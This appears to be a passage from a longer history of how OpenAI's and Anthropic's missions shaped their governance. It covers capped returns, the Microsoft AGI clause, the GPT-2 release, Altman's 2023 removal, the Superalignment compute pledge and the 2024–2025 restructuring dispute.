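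OpenAI agreed in advance with each limited partner on a cap on returns, and anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples as the risks fell, and Altman reportedly said in 2021 that the cap was down to a single-digit multiple.

An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated on the day of the announcement. If the stake would have paid $3 billion without a cap, the investor gets $1 billion and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion. If it would have paid $900 million, the investor keeps all of it.

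Vice called OpenAI's caps on returns "extremely modest". Very few investments return 100 times the money, so a cap at that level would probably have made no difference. But OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. In that case the cap would give most of an enormous fortune to a charity, though an investor who doubted the forecast could accept the cap without expecting to lose anything. An ordinary start-up would not have offered such a term, so the mission explains the cap. It could constrain OpenAI only if the company kept it until the profits arrived, and in October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock.

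The rules on control took effect immediately. Everyone who invested or joined signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. In March 2019, three of the board's eight members (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) worked for the company. The other five did not, but one of them was Reid Hoffman, whose charitable foundation was among the first investors.

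Under these agreements, OpenAI's investors accepted in writing that the mission came before profit. Newmark and Buckmaster had no such agreement at craigslist when they took eBay's money and argued afterwards that their community came first. Not For Private Gain quotes a later version of OpenAI's agreement, under which the duty to the mission and Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors would therefore have had a weak case against a board that gave up money for the mission. The agreements gave much less protection against a board that neglected the mission, because the public had not signed them and could not enforce them. OpenAI also reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes".

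OpenAI also warned investors that they could lose everything and would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. heise online's *Investments are donations* reported that the warning was on OpenAI's website in 2024, when the company was already considering a more conventional structure that might attract investors. The warning is partly ordinary legal caution, since any risky company tells investors that they may lose their money. The remark about the role of money is harder to explain that way, and suggests that its writer took AGI seriously.

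### Microsoft's billion and the AGI exclusion

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI would spend much of its computing budget with its new investor. Brockman wrote that the most obvious way to cover costs was to build a product, but that this would mean "changing our focus". OpenAI would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Four months earlier, OpenAI had said it hoped to work out how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI".

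Microsoft was buying rights only to OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technology. Once the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had attained AGI, that system would be excluded from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms, as VentureBeat explained. DeepMind's founders had made the same arrangement in their secret agreement with Google, which gave Google everything up to AGI but not AGI itself. The concession was easy for Microsoft to make in 2019, when AGI seemed remote to most people there.

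The AGI clause in their agreement gave OpenAI and Microsoft an awkward incentive as the technology improved. OpenAI's board could cut Microsoft off from the most valuable system by declaring that it was AGI, so Microsoft had a strong reason to want a strict definition. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) cites leaked documents in which the two companies tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, and argues that a contractual threshold like this may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do. The profit threshold also has little to do with the Charter's definition, since a company could build a system that outperforms people at most work before earning $100 billion from it, or earn the money from a much less capable system.

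In October 2025 OpenAI announced new terms under which an expert panel would verify any claim to have reached AGI. Under further terms in April 2026, OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft's licence would run through 2032. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. As far as is publicly known, the clause never kept a model from Microsoft.

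### Withholding GPT-2 and selling GPT-3

Less than four weeks before it announced the capped-profit company, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 on safety grounds. GPT-2 wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word, which it had learned to do from eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. In it, OpenAI quoted its Charter's prediction that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

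By May OpenAI had settled on what it called a staged release of GPT-2. It published a model about a quarter of the full size that month, one half the full size in August, and the full model in November. The pauses gave outside researchers time to study the risks. A group at Cornell University found that people rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than the half-sized model's (6.91 out of 10 against 6.72). Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. After nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

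Many AI researchers thought the claimed danger of GPT-2 was mostly good publicity. A post carried by Zeus News said that the world had "lost its mind" over a "slightly bigger, slightly more coherent language model". EFF, the digital rights group, objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others doubted that withholding the model achieved anything. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated it. Vanya Cohen, who had also replicated it, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that secrecy slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting their own output.

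Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that anyone who built AGI would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle risky research. He said there were none from within AI, so OpenAI was generating its own. This is a better defence of the staged release than the risk from GPT-2 itself, which turned out to be small, and it doesn't depend on the model being hard to copy. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good in this case because others could easily replicate the work, but might set a useful precedent.

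OpenAI's mission probably explains its decision to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI had predicted in its Charter, ten months before the February announcement, that it would publish less, and it kept to its release schedule after others had released larger models, when there was little attention left to win. The alarm was not absurd by the standards of the day. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), recalled searching an earlier system's output in 2016 for one plausible sentence, and being "pretty shocked" by GPT-2. Still, the publicity came at a good time for a laboratory about to look for investors, and the February post ended with a line about hiring. The mission constrained OpenAI very little, because the company had nothing to sell in 2019 and lost no revenue by waiting.

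OpenAI had a product to sell in June 2020, when it offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted the contrast with GPT-2, which OpenAI had withheld for fear of misuse.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The money would help pay for research, most businesses could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. Anyone who downloads a model can do what they like with it, but OpenAI could review each application before it went live and cut off customers who used the API for harassment or spam. This difference makes the two decisions consistent. Selling access also served OpenAI's commercial interests, because a company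 that wants to charge for a model has to keep people from downloading it for free.

A software company with no mission would very likely have sold GPT-3 in the same way. The mission may explain the reviews, which took staff time and turned some customers away, but it served mainly to justify the sale. OpenAI openly listed money first among its reasons for selling. That September, OpenAI (2020) licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for its own products and did not say whether the rules for API customers would apply there. Within eighteen months, OpenAI had gone from leaving commercial products until after AGI, to licensing its technology to avoid building a product, to selling one.

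### Why Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei had led the research behind GPT-2 and GPT-3. On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that he was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a project that would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The announcement presented the split as friendly. Amodei had told staff that OpenAI would "do really great things" and that they all shared the goal of safe AGI.

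Perrigo's 2024 profile gives a later, less friendly account. One person who spoke to Amodei at the time said that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. Amodei told Perrigo that the decision came down to trust and that his co-founders were "doing this for the right reasons", but he declined to comment on whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI. By November 2026 he was describing the decision as a strategy, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he founded Anthropic on the theory that a company building AI carefully could reduce the risk from the whole industry.

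These reasons are compatible, and in 2020 both sides had cause to be polite. The preference for research over products fits the timing, because OpenAI had launched its API and licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft earlier that year, but it explains little of what happened afterwards, since Anthropic built a very large business selling Claude. Distrust fits better, because Amodei's group did not object to building large models. They had just built the largest ones at OpenAI and went on to build more. Leaving changed who would decide how to use them. Sutskever and Brockman had made a similar argument to Musk in 2017. However, only one anonymous source says outright that Amodei distrusted OpenAI's leaders, and by 2026 Amodei was running their main competitor.

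The new company's legal form also suggests that the founders cared much more about who made the decisions than about limiting profits. They made Anthropic a PBC, which is allowed but not required to give up profit for its mission, with no cap on returns and no nonprofit parent. "We mostly run the business like normal," Amodei told Perrigo, except when the company's choices affect people outside the transaction who never consented to it. This was a simpler offer to investors than OpenAI LP's because they could keep all the gains on their shares, but it promised less to everyone else.

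Some of Anthropic's earliest money came from people who shared its founders' fears about AI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and took AI risk seriously early on. Moskovitz had donated to OpenAI and fallen out with its leaders as it became more of a business. He says he and his wife invested in Anthropic "to promote safety" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*), a reason for investing that an ordinary start-up could not have offered.

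Sam Bankman-Fried, who also identified as an effective altruist, invested $500 million in Anthropic through his cryptocurrency firm FTX, which later collapsed, and he went to prison for fraud. In March 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate, which had to repay the people he had defrauded, sold most of the stake to a group of investors and kept the rest. Investors' beliefs are therefore a poor long-term safeguard for a mission, because whoever buys their shares may not hold them.

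### Building dangerous models in order to study them

Amodei argues that people worried about AI have reason to build it because nobody knows in advance which dangers advanced systems will pose. He calls this "an empirical question" and thinks that answering it requires building and studying powerful systems. If making them safe turns out to be nearly impossible, he wants Anthropic to have strong enough evidence to convince governments. Shane Legg said something similar in 2011.

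The argument has some merit, because researchers who study a model's inner workings need access to the model itself, and OpenAI's API gave outsiders only text. In May 2024 Anthropic announced that it had found millions of "features", patterns inside a version of Claude that correspond to individual concepts, and that it could change the model's behaviour by switching them on and off. Its researchers could hardly have done that with a competitor's closed model. But studying a model doesn't require selling it, and critics told Perrigo that another company at the frontier adds to the competitive pressure that makes AI dangerous. Amodei accepts part of this criticism, writing in 2026 that being ahead "also accelerates the field". But he thinks a leading company can also push its rivals to adopt safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top".

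The plan was also expensive. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3, released in 2024, at between $30 million and $300 million, and expected the next models to cost about $1 billion. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over its direction, but they ended up with much the same case for raising capital, which was that their mission required frontier models and only investors could pay for them.

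### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then about 50 people, finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment across the industry. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, NDTV reports.

Amodei says that he feared starting an arms race by releasing Claude first. In an interview quoted by Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, he said that Anthropic was free to release it once someone else had started the race, and that "probably the world gained a few months". Perrigo estimates that the decision to wait probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and NDTV says that the company lost its lead in the market as a result.

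Nobody can check these figures, because nobody knows how well Claude would have sold. ChatGPT had OpenAI's name and Microsoft's computers behind it, and a start-up of 50 people might have struggled to serve millions of users. ChatGPT's release at the end of November removed fear of starting a race as a reason to hold Claude back, yet Anthropic took more than three months to release it, so some of the earlier delay may have been ordinary preparation. Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from Amodei, who described it in interviews after ChatGPT had shown how much such a product could be worth.

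Even so, among the choices OpenAI and Anthropic made between 2019 and 2022, Anthropic's decision to delay launching Claude is the most likely case of a mission constraining a company. Anthropic had a working product and needed money. No law or contract required it to wait, and an ordinary start-up would have had every reason to launch first. Many people who worried about AI safety took the decision as proof that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. That reputation may have made up for part of what the company lost by waiting, though Amodei could not have counted on it in the summer of 2022, when hardly anyone outside the company knew that Claude existed. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that shortly before the company listed its shares in 2026, its founders told investors they were prepared to make the same decision again.

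## OpenAI's board removes Altman, and safety staff leave, 2023 to 2024

### The extinction statement

After ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, its founders had to discuss in public the dangers they had been emailing each other about since 2015. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. CIO Dive noted that Microsoft's Kevin Scott had also signed, but nobody from Amazon had.

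Some people took the statement as a sincere warning. Others thought the companies were asking for regulation that would suit them.

The main evidence for sincerity is that Altman and DeepMind's Shane Legg had said similar things years earlier, when they had no product to protect. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely, and Bengio was an academic, so neither stood to gain from rules that favoured large companies.

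The sceptics could point out that two weeks earlier Altman had told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Licensing costs an established company little and can keep newcomers out, although Altman also asked for small companies and open-source projects to be spared. In June, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act, which would have put obligations on OpenAI itself. In March, according to WNYC Studios' *The Creator of ChatGPT on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, more than a thousand technology experts had signed a letter calling for a six-month moratorium on certain AI research. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign it.

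Both readings can be right, since someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still prefer the rules that hurt their own company least. The fear was probably real, but the statement didn't require its signers to do anything, so it isn't evidence that their missions constrained them.

### The case against Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had complete legal control over the company. It chose its own members, and no investor, including Microsoft, had a seat on it. By November 2023 it had six directors, any four of whom could dismiss the chief executive. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner studied AI policy at Georgetown University. The last three held no equity in OpenAI.

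David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important jobs. He said a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but the point is uncontroversial.

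Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said in an October 2025 deposition that he had not acted because most of the board was friendly with Altman, and that this changed when several directors left in quick succession. At the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

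Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. She had complained to Altman herself in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Field reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that she complained that people at OpenAI mentioned a $100 million revenue target more than any other, and that Altman did not mind how the company reached it.

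Toner also had a conflict with Altman. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed it with Altman, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. A month later, he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

### Five days in November

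On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision on Friday, after giving Microsoft hardly any notice. OpenAI (2023) said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's ability to do its job. The announcement restated the mission but gave no example of anything Altman had said or concealed. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, though they wanted him to stay as an employee. He resigned that day.

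McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives warned the board in a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with the mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying it would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that it was definitely not true at the time.

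According to the Daily Journal, Altman testified that the board asked him on Saturday morning to come back. This fits his messages from the time, in which he complained to Murati that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend, with Anthropic's leaders taking charge. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other. He remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei in which Anthropic expressed "excitement" (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, and recalled the other directors as "a lot more supportive". OpenAI's Charter promises to help a safety-conscious rival on the verge of AGI instead of competing with it. The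 merger would have been the closest OpenAI has come to keeping that promise, although the directors were looking for a way out of a crisis rather than responding to a rival's progress toward AGI.

On Sunday the board told staff that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Murati told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name to the statement. At about 2:30 on Monday morning she texted Altman that things looked "directionally very bad". The directors replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.

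Nadella then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. More than 750 people, nearly the whole staff, signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. They wrote that the way the directors had removed Altman had "undermined our mission and company". Murati's signature came first, and Sutskever signed too, three days after he and the other directors announced Altman's removal. He told the jury in 2026 that he had not wanted OpenAI to be destroyed (*Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*). He was also one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders, though he testified that he was not worried about losing his equity.

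Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

### Candour and safety

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal but a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Newsday. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Nothing the directors have said since supports the theory, widespread in the week of the removal, that they had seen something frightening in OpenAI's research. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her complaint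 that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another.

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

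Still, some of what the directors thought Altman had lied about concerned safety. Murati testified that he had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release (summarised in AInauten's *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Schizer said that a board should not tolerate such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He based his opinion on the facts as Musk's lawyers described them and did not investigate them himself.

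The directors had not investigated this episode very thoroughly either. Sutskever's memo relied on Murati's account, and he never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

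Altman denies the charge. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that on the stand he blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board". He also doubts that candour was the directors' full reason. A text from Murati gives him some support. She told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit, and only wanted to keep his "hand" off AGI. She was paraphrasing people she was by then working against, but the objection she described sounds broader than a complaint about missing information.

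This evidence suggests that the dispute was about candour, and that candour mattered so much to the directors because of safety. OpenAI's nonprofit directors worked part-time and depended on Altman to tell them what the company was building and how it had tested it. McCauley testified that they had begun to doubt whether their oversight was meaningful just as the stakes for safety were about to rise. The directors did not name a dangerous model or tell OpenAI to slow down, and an ordinary board might also dismiss a chief executive it thought dishonest. But an ordinary board would probably have included investors, who would have asked how the dismissal would affect the company's value. The mission explains why OpenAI had directors who could ignore that question.

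### Why legal control was not enough

The board had the legal power to replace OpenAI's chief executive but could not make staff work for the new one. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and held a licence to its pre-AGI technology. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, it could have continued their work with much the same people and models, and the nonprofit would have controlled very little.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was about to let them sell some of their shares to investors at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and his removal put the sale in doubt. The sale went ahead early in 2024. Employees had agreed to put the Charter ahead of their own stakes. That agreement might have defeated a lawsuit by anyone who lost money, but employees were still free to leave.

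Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, signed the letter for a reason other than her shares. She testified that she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Her reasoning also shows a flaw in Toner's answer to the executives. OpenAI's mission concerns AGI and not the survival of OpenAI, so a board could consistently prefer closing the company to letting it do harm. But once Nadella had made his offer, closing OpenAI would have moved the work to a company whose directors had no such mission, rather than stopping it.

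The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They accused Altman of dishonesty without showing the staff any evidence, and the two people who had supplied most of it to the board would not defend the decision. Toner said Murati had been "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the board had been a significant factor. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would determine the outcome.

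If Murati and Sutskever had explained themselves on the first day, the board might have kept enough staff to survive. It would still have faced Microsoft's offer and a pending share sale. OpenAI's directors, like the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, could defy the people with the money but could not get the result they wanted.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike. Its job was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In announcing the team, OpenAI wrote that such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". It pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over those four years.

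This pledge was a much better test of the mission than the extinction statement. It was public and included a number, and keeping it would have been expensive because OpenAI could not have used the same chips to serve ChatGPT's customers or train its next model.

Six sources interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said that OpenAI never gave its safety team the promised 20 per cent and never set a clear way of calculating it. Quartz adds that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

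OpenAI had pledged its safety team a fifth of only the computing power it had already secured by July 2023. If, for example, that supply was 100,000 chips and grew to a million by 2027, the team's 20,000 chips would be 2 per cent of the new total. Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the team's share would have shrunk every year. The sources say the team did not come close to getting even the amount pledged.

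Leike resigned in May 2024, the same week as Sutskever. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a criticism Fortune (2025) later included in an account of staff concerns about Altman. He said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power. Leike went to Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor that shared his priorities. Sutskever, by contrast, testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, which became Safe Superintelligence.

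OpenAI disbanded the team within days and said it would spread the work across its research groups. Altman did not dispute Leike's account. In a reply quoted by The Blaze, he agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and promised that the company would do it. He and Brockman then published a longer defence, saying it was fine for safety work to delay releases. OpenAI still had more than three years to provide the computing power, but the team that was supposed to use it no longer existed.

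OpenAI's mission explains why it made the promise, which probably helped it recruit people who worried about AI. But the promise constrained OpenAI very little, because nobody outside the company could enforce it, and the people inside who cared most about it could only complain or resign.

### The exit agreements and the right to warn

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to disparage the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, meaning shares or similar interests they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to give up equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

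Many companies pay departing staff extra for a promise not to criticise the company. Threatening to take back what people have already earned is much less common. Such a threat was especially damaging at OpenAI because former employees were among the few people who knew whether the company was following its Charter and might be willing to say so.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Piper then published company documents that he had signed, which gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed without reading closely, as chief executives often do, but the threat was company policy rather than one lawyer's mistake. OpenAI had used the agreements for years, but within about a week of Piper's first article it apologised, removed the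 clause and told most former employees that it was releasing them from their promises not to disparage it.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the risks they feared from AI were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public after these channels had failed.

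The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, since it would leave employees to judge when the internal process had failed. OpenAI agreed that debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline and a new safety and security committee. Altman sat on that committee when the board created it in May, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. In September OpenAI removed him from the committee, appointed Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter to lead it, and gave it the power to delay a model's release. These changes were an improvement, and more useful to an internal critic than the hotline alone.

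Safety staff still kept leaving. By August, nearly half of those who had worked on AGI safety had left, according to a former researcher's count in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). Some former employees later opposed OpenAI's restructuring plan.

Campbell left late in 2024, when OpenAI dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI. She testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products while she worked there, and that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less experience in safety than their predecessors. OpenAI's lawyer asked her whether AI development required massive amounts of computing power. She agreed that commercial products did, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". In 2019, when OpenAI publicly explained why a nonprofit needed investors, it had said that the mission did require that computing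 power.

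## OpenAI's fight over leaving nonprofit control, 2024 to 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI again cited its need for computing power, this time to justify ending its nonprofit's control of the business. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. OpenAI (2024) now wrote that it needed "more capital than we'd imagined", and that investors putting in such sums wanted "conventional equity". Former staff and charities objected, and two state attorneys general intervened. By October 2025 OpenAI had switched to ordinary shares but kept a nonprofit parent.

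### Why investors wanted ordinary shares

Investors in the capped-profit company had accepted limited returns, a warning that OpenAI might spend all its income on research, and commercial licences that excluded AGI. Fortune (2024) pointed out that they would therefore have earned nothing from AGI, which might be OpenAI's most valuable product.

In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), its lawyers told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure. They added that the investments OpenAI had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes", which means it had accepted money on terms that depended on a restructuring before either attorney general had agreed to one. The lawyers also pointed to rivals' funding, including more than $12 billion raised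 by Musk's xAI and $75 billion committed to AI by Google.

The lawyers were writing for a client that wanted the attorney general's consent, and they named none of the investors who had declined. OpenAI's valuation was also rising quickly under the old structure. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the company was worth $157 billion in October 2024 and was reportedly seeking money at a $340 billion valuation by January 2025. But some investors may have paid more because they expected the profit cap to be removed, so the rise does not show that they were happy with the cap.

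OpenAI also complained in December that its structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". It had designed the structure that way in 2019 and told investors so in writing. The complaint is good evidence that the mission had begun to constrain the company, and that this was why OpenAI wanted to loosen the constraint.

### What the nonprofit would have lost

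Under the December plan, OpenAI would turn the capped-profit company into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares. The nonprofit would swap its existing rights for some of those shares, at a value supported by independent financial advisers. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire its own staff and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said the plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

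The plan would have given the nonprofit only a minority shareholder's powers over the company. It did not mention OpenAI's earlier promise that the nonprofit would govern any AGI, and it left out the caps on investors' returns.

Many charities could reasonably make such a trade. A health charity that sells a hospital and spends the proceeds on clinics is still improving health. But OpenAI's charity existed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and controlling a leading AGI developer was probably the most useful thing it could do for that purpose. A large budget for schools and medical research would do a lot of good but give the charity hardly any influence over how anyone built AGI.

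### The case against the plan

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, quickly warned of "red flags". In The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024), he asked how OpenAI would divide the voting rights, and worried that a well-funded nonprofit working on other things would leave the public benefit corporation free to become a "normal company". He thought the mission should still govern product decisions, including pricing and safety measures.

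Other former employees filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard" and "critical to OpenAI's ability to attract and retain talent". OpenAI said it needed ordinary shares partly to compete for researchers, but some of its researchers had evidently joined because of the structure it now wanted to replace. In their letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers quoted these passages as praise for the 2019 arrangement. The passages did praise it, but the former employees wanted OpenAI to keep it.

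The open letter from Not For Private Gain objected that only shareholders could hold a PBC's directors to the mission. The plan would also have left the attorneys general with almost no say in how the business developed AI once the charity stopped controlling it. Goldblatt's warning about organisations that start with a mission and later adopt the PBC form fits this plan closely, because directors previously bound to put the mission first would have gained legal protection for putting it second.

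On 9 April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, value the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit properly and distribute them to charities fully independent of OpenAI. They made a charitable trust claim, which is a claim that assets given for a charitable purpose have gone to some other use. They argued that all the nonprofit's assets were subject to such a trust and that the nonprofit had failed to protect them. They also said that employees had benefited privately and that the nonprofit was breaking the terms of its tax exemption. They compared OpenAI with the health charities that became for-profit companies in the 1990s.

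OpenAI's lawyers answered on 15 May. They said the nonprofit's assets were mainly its stakes in the capped-profit company. According to the lawyers, the nonprofit had received shares in that company in 2019 in exchange for what it handed over, at a fair value set by an independent valuation, and nobody had diverted those shares to private use. They argued that employees' stakes served the mission because OpenAI could not build safe AGI without good researchers. They also said it was not unusual for a charity to control a business, citing the Mozilla Foundation, which controls the company that makes Firefox.

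This is a fair answer to the charge that the nonprofit gave its property away in 2019, but a much weaker defence of the December plan. Under that plan, the nonprofit would have lost its power to direct the business, which was also valuable. The Mozilla example supports the critics, because the Mozilla Foundation kept control.

On 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. That was correct by then, because OpenAI had dropped this central feature of its December plan ten days earlier. But when the coalition wrote its petition on 9 April, ending the nonprofit's control had been OpenAI's published plan for more than three months.

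### The reversal of May 2025

OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. Altman told employees that the decision came after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Fortune (2025) described the decision as a reversal after months of pursuing a plan to leave nonprofit control.

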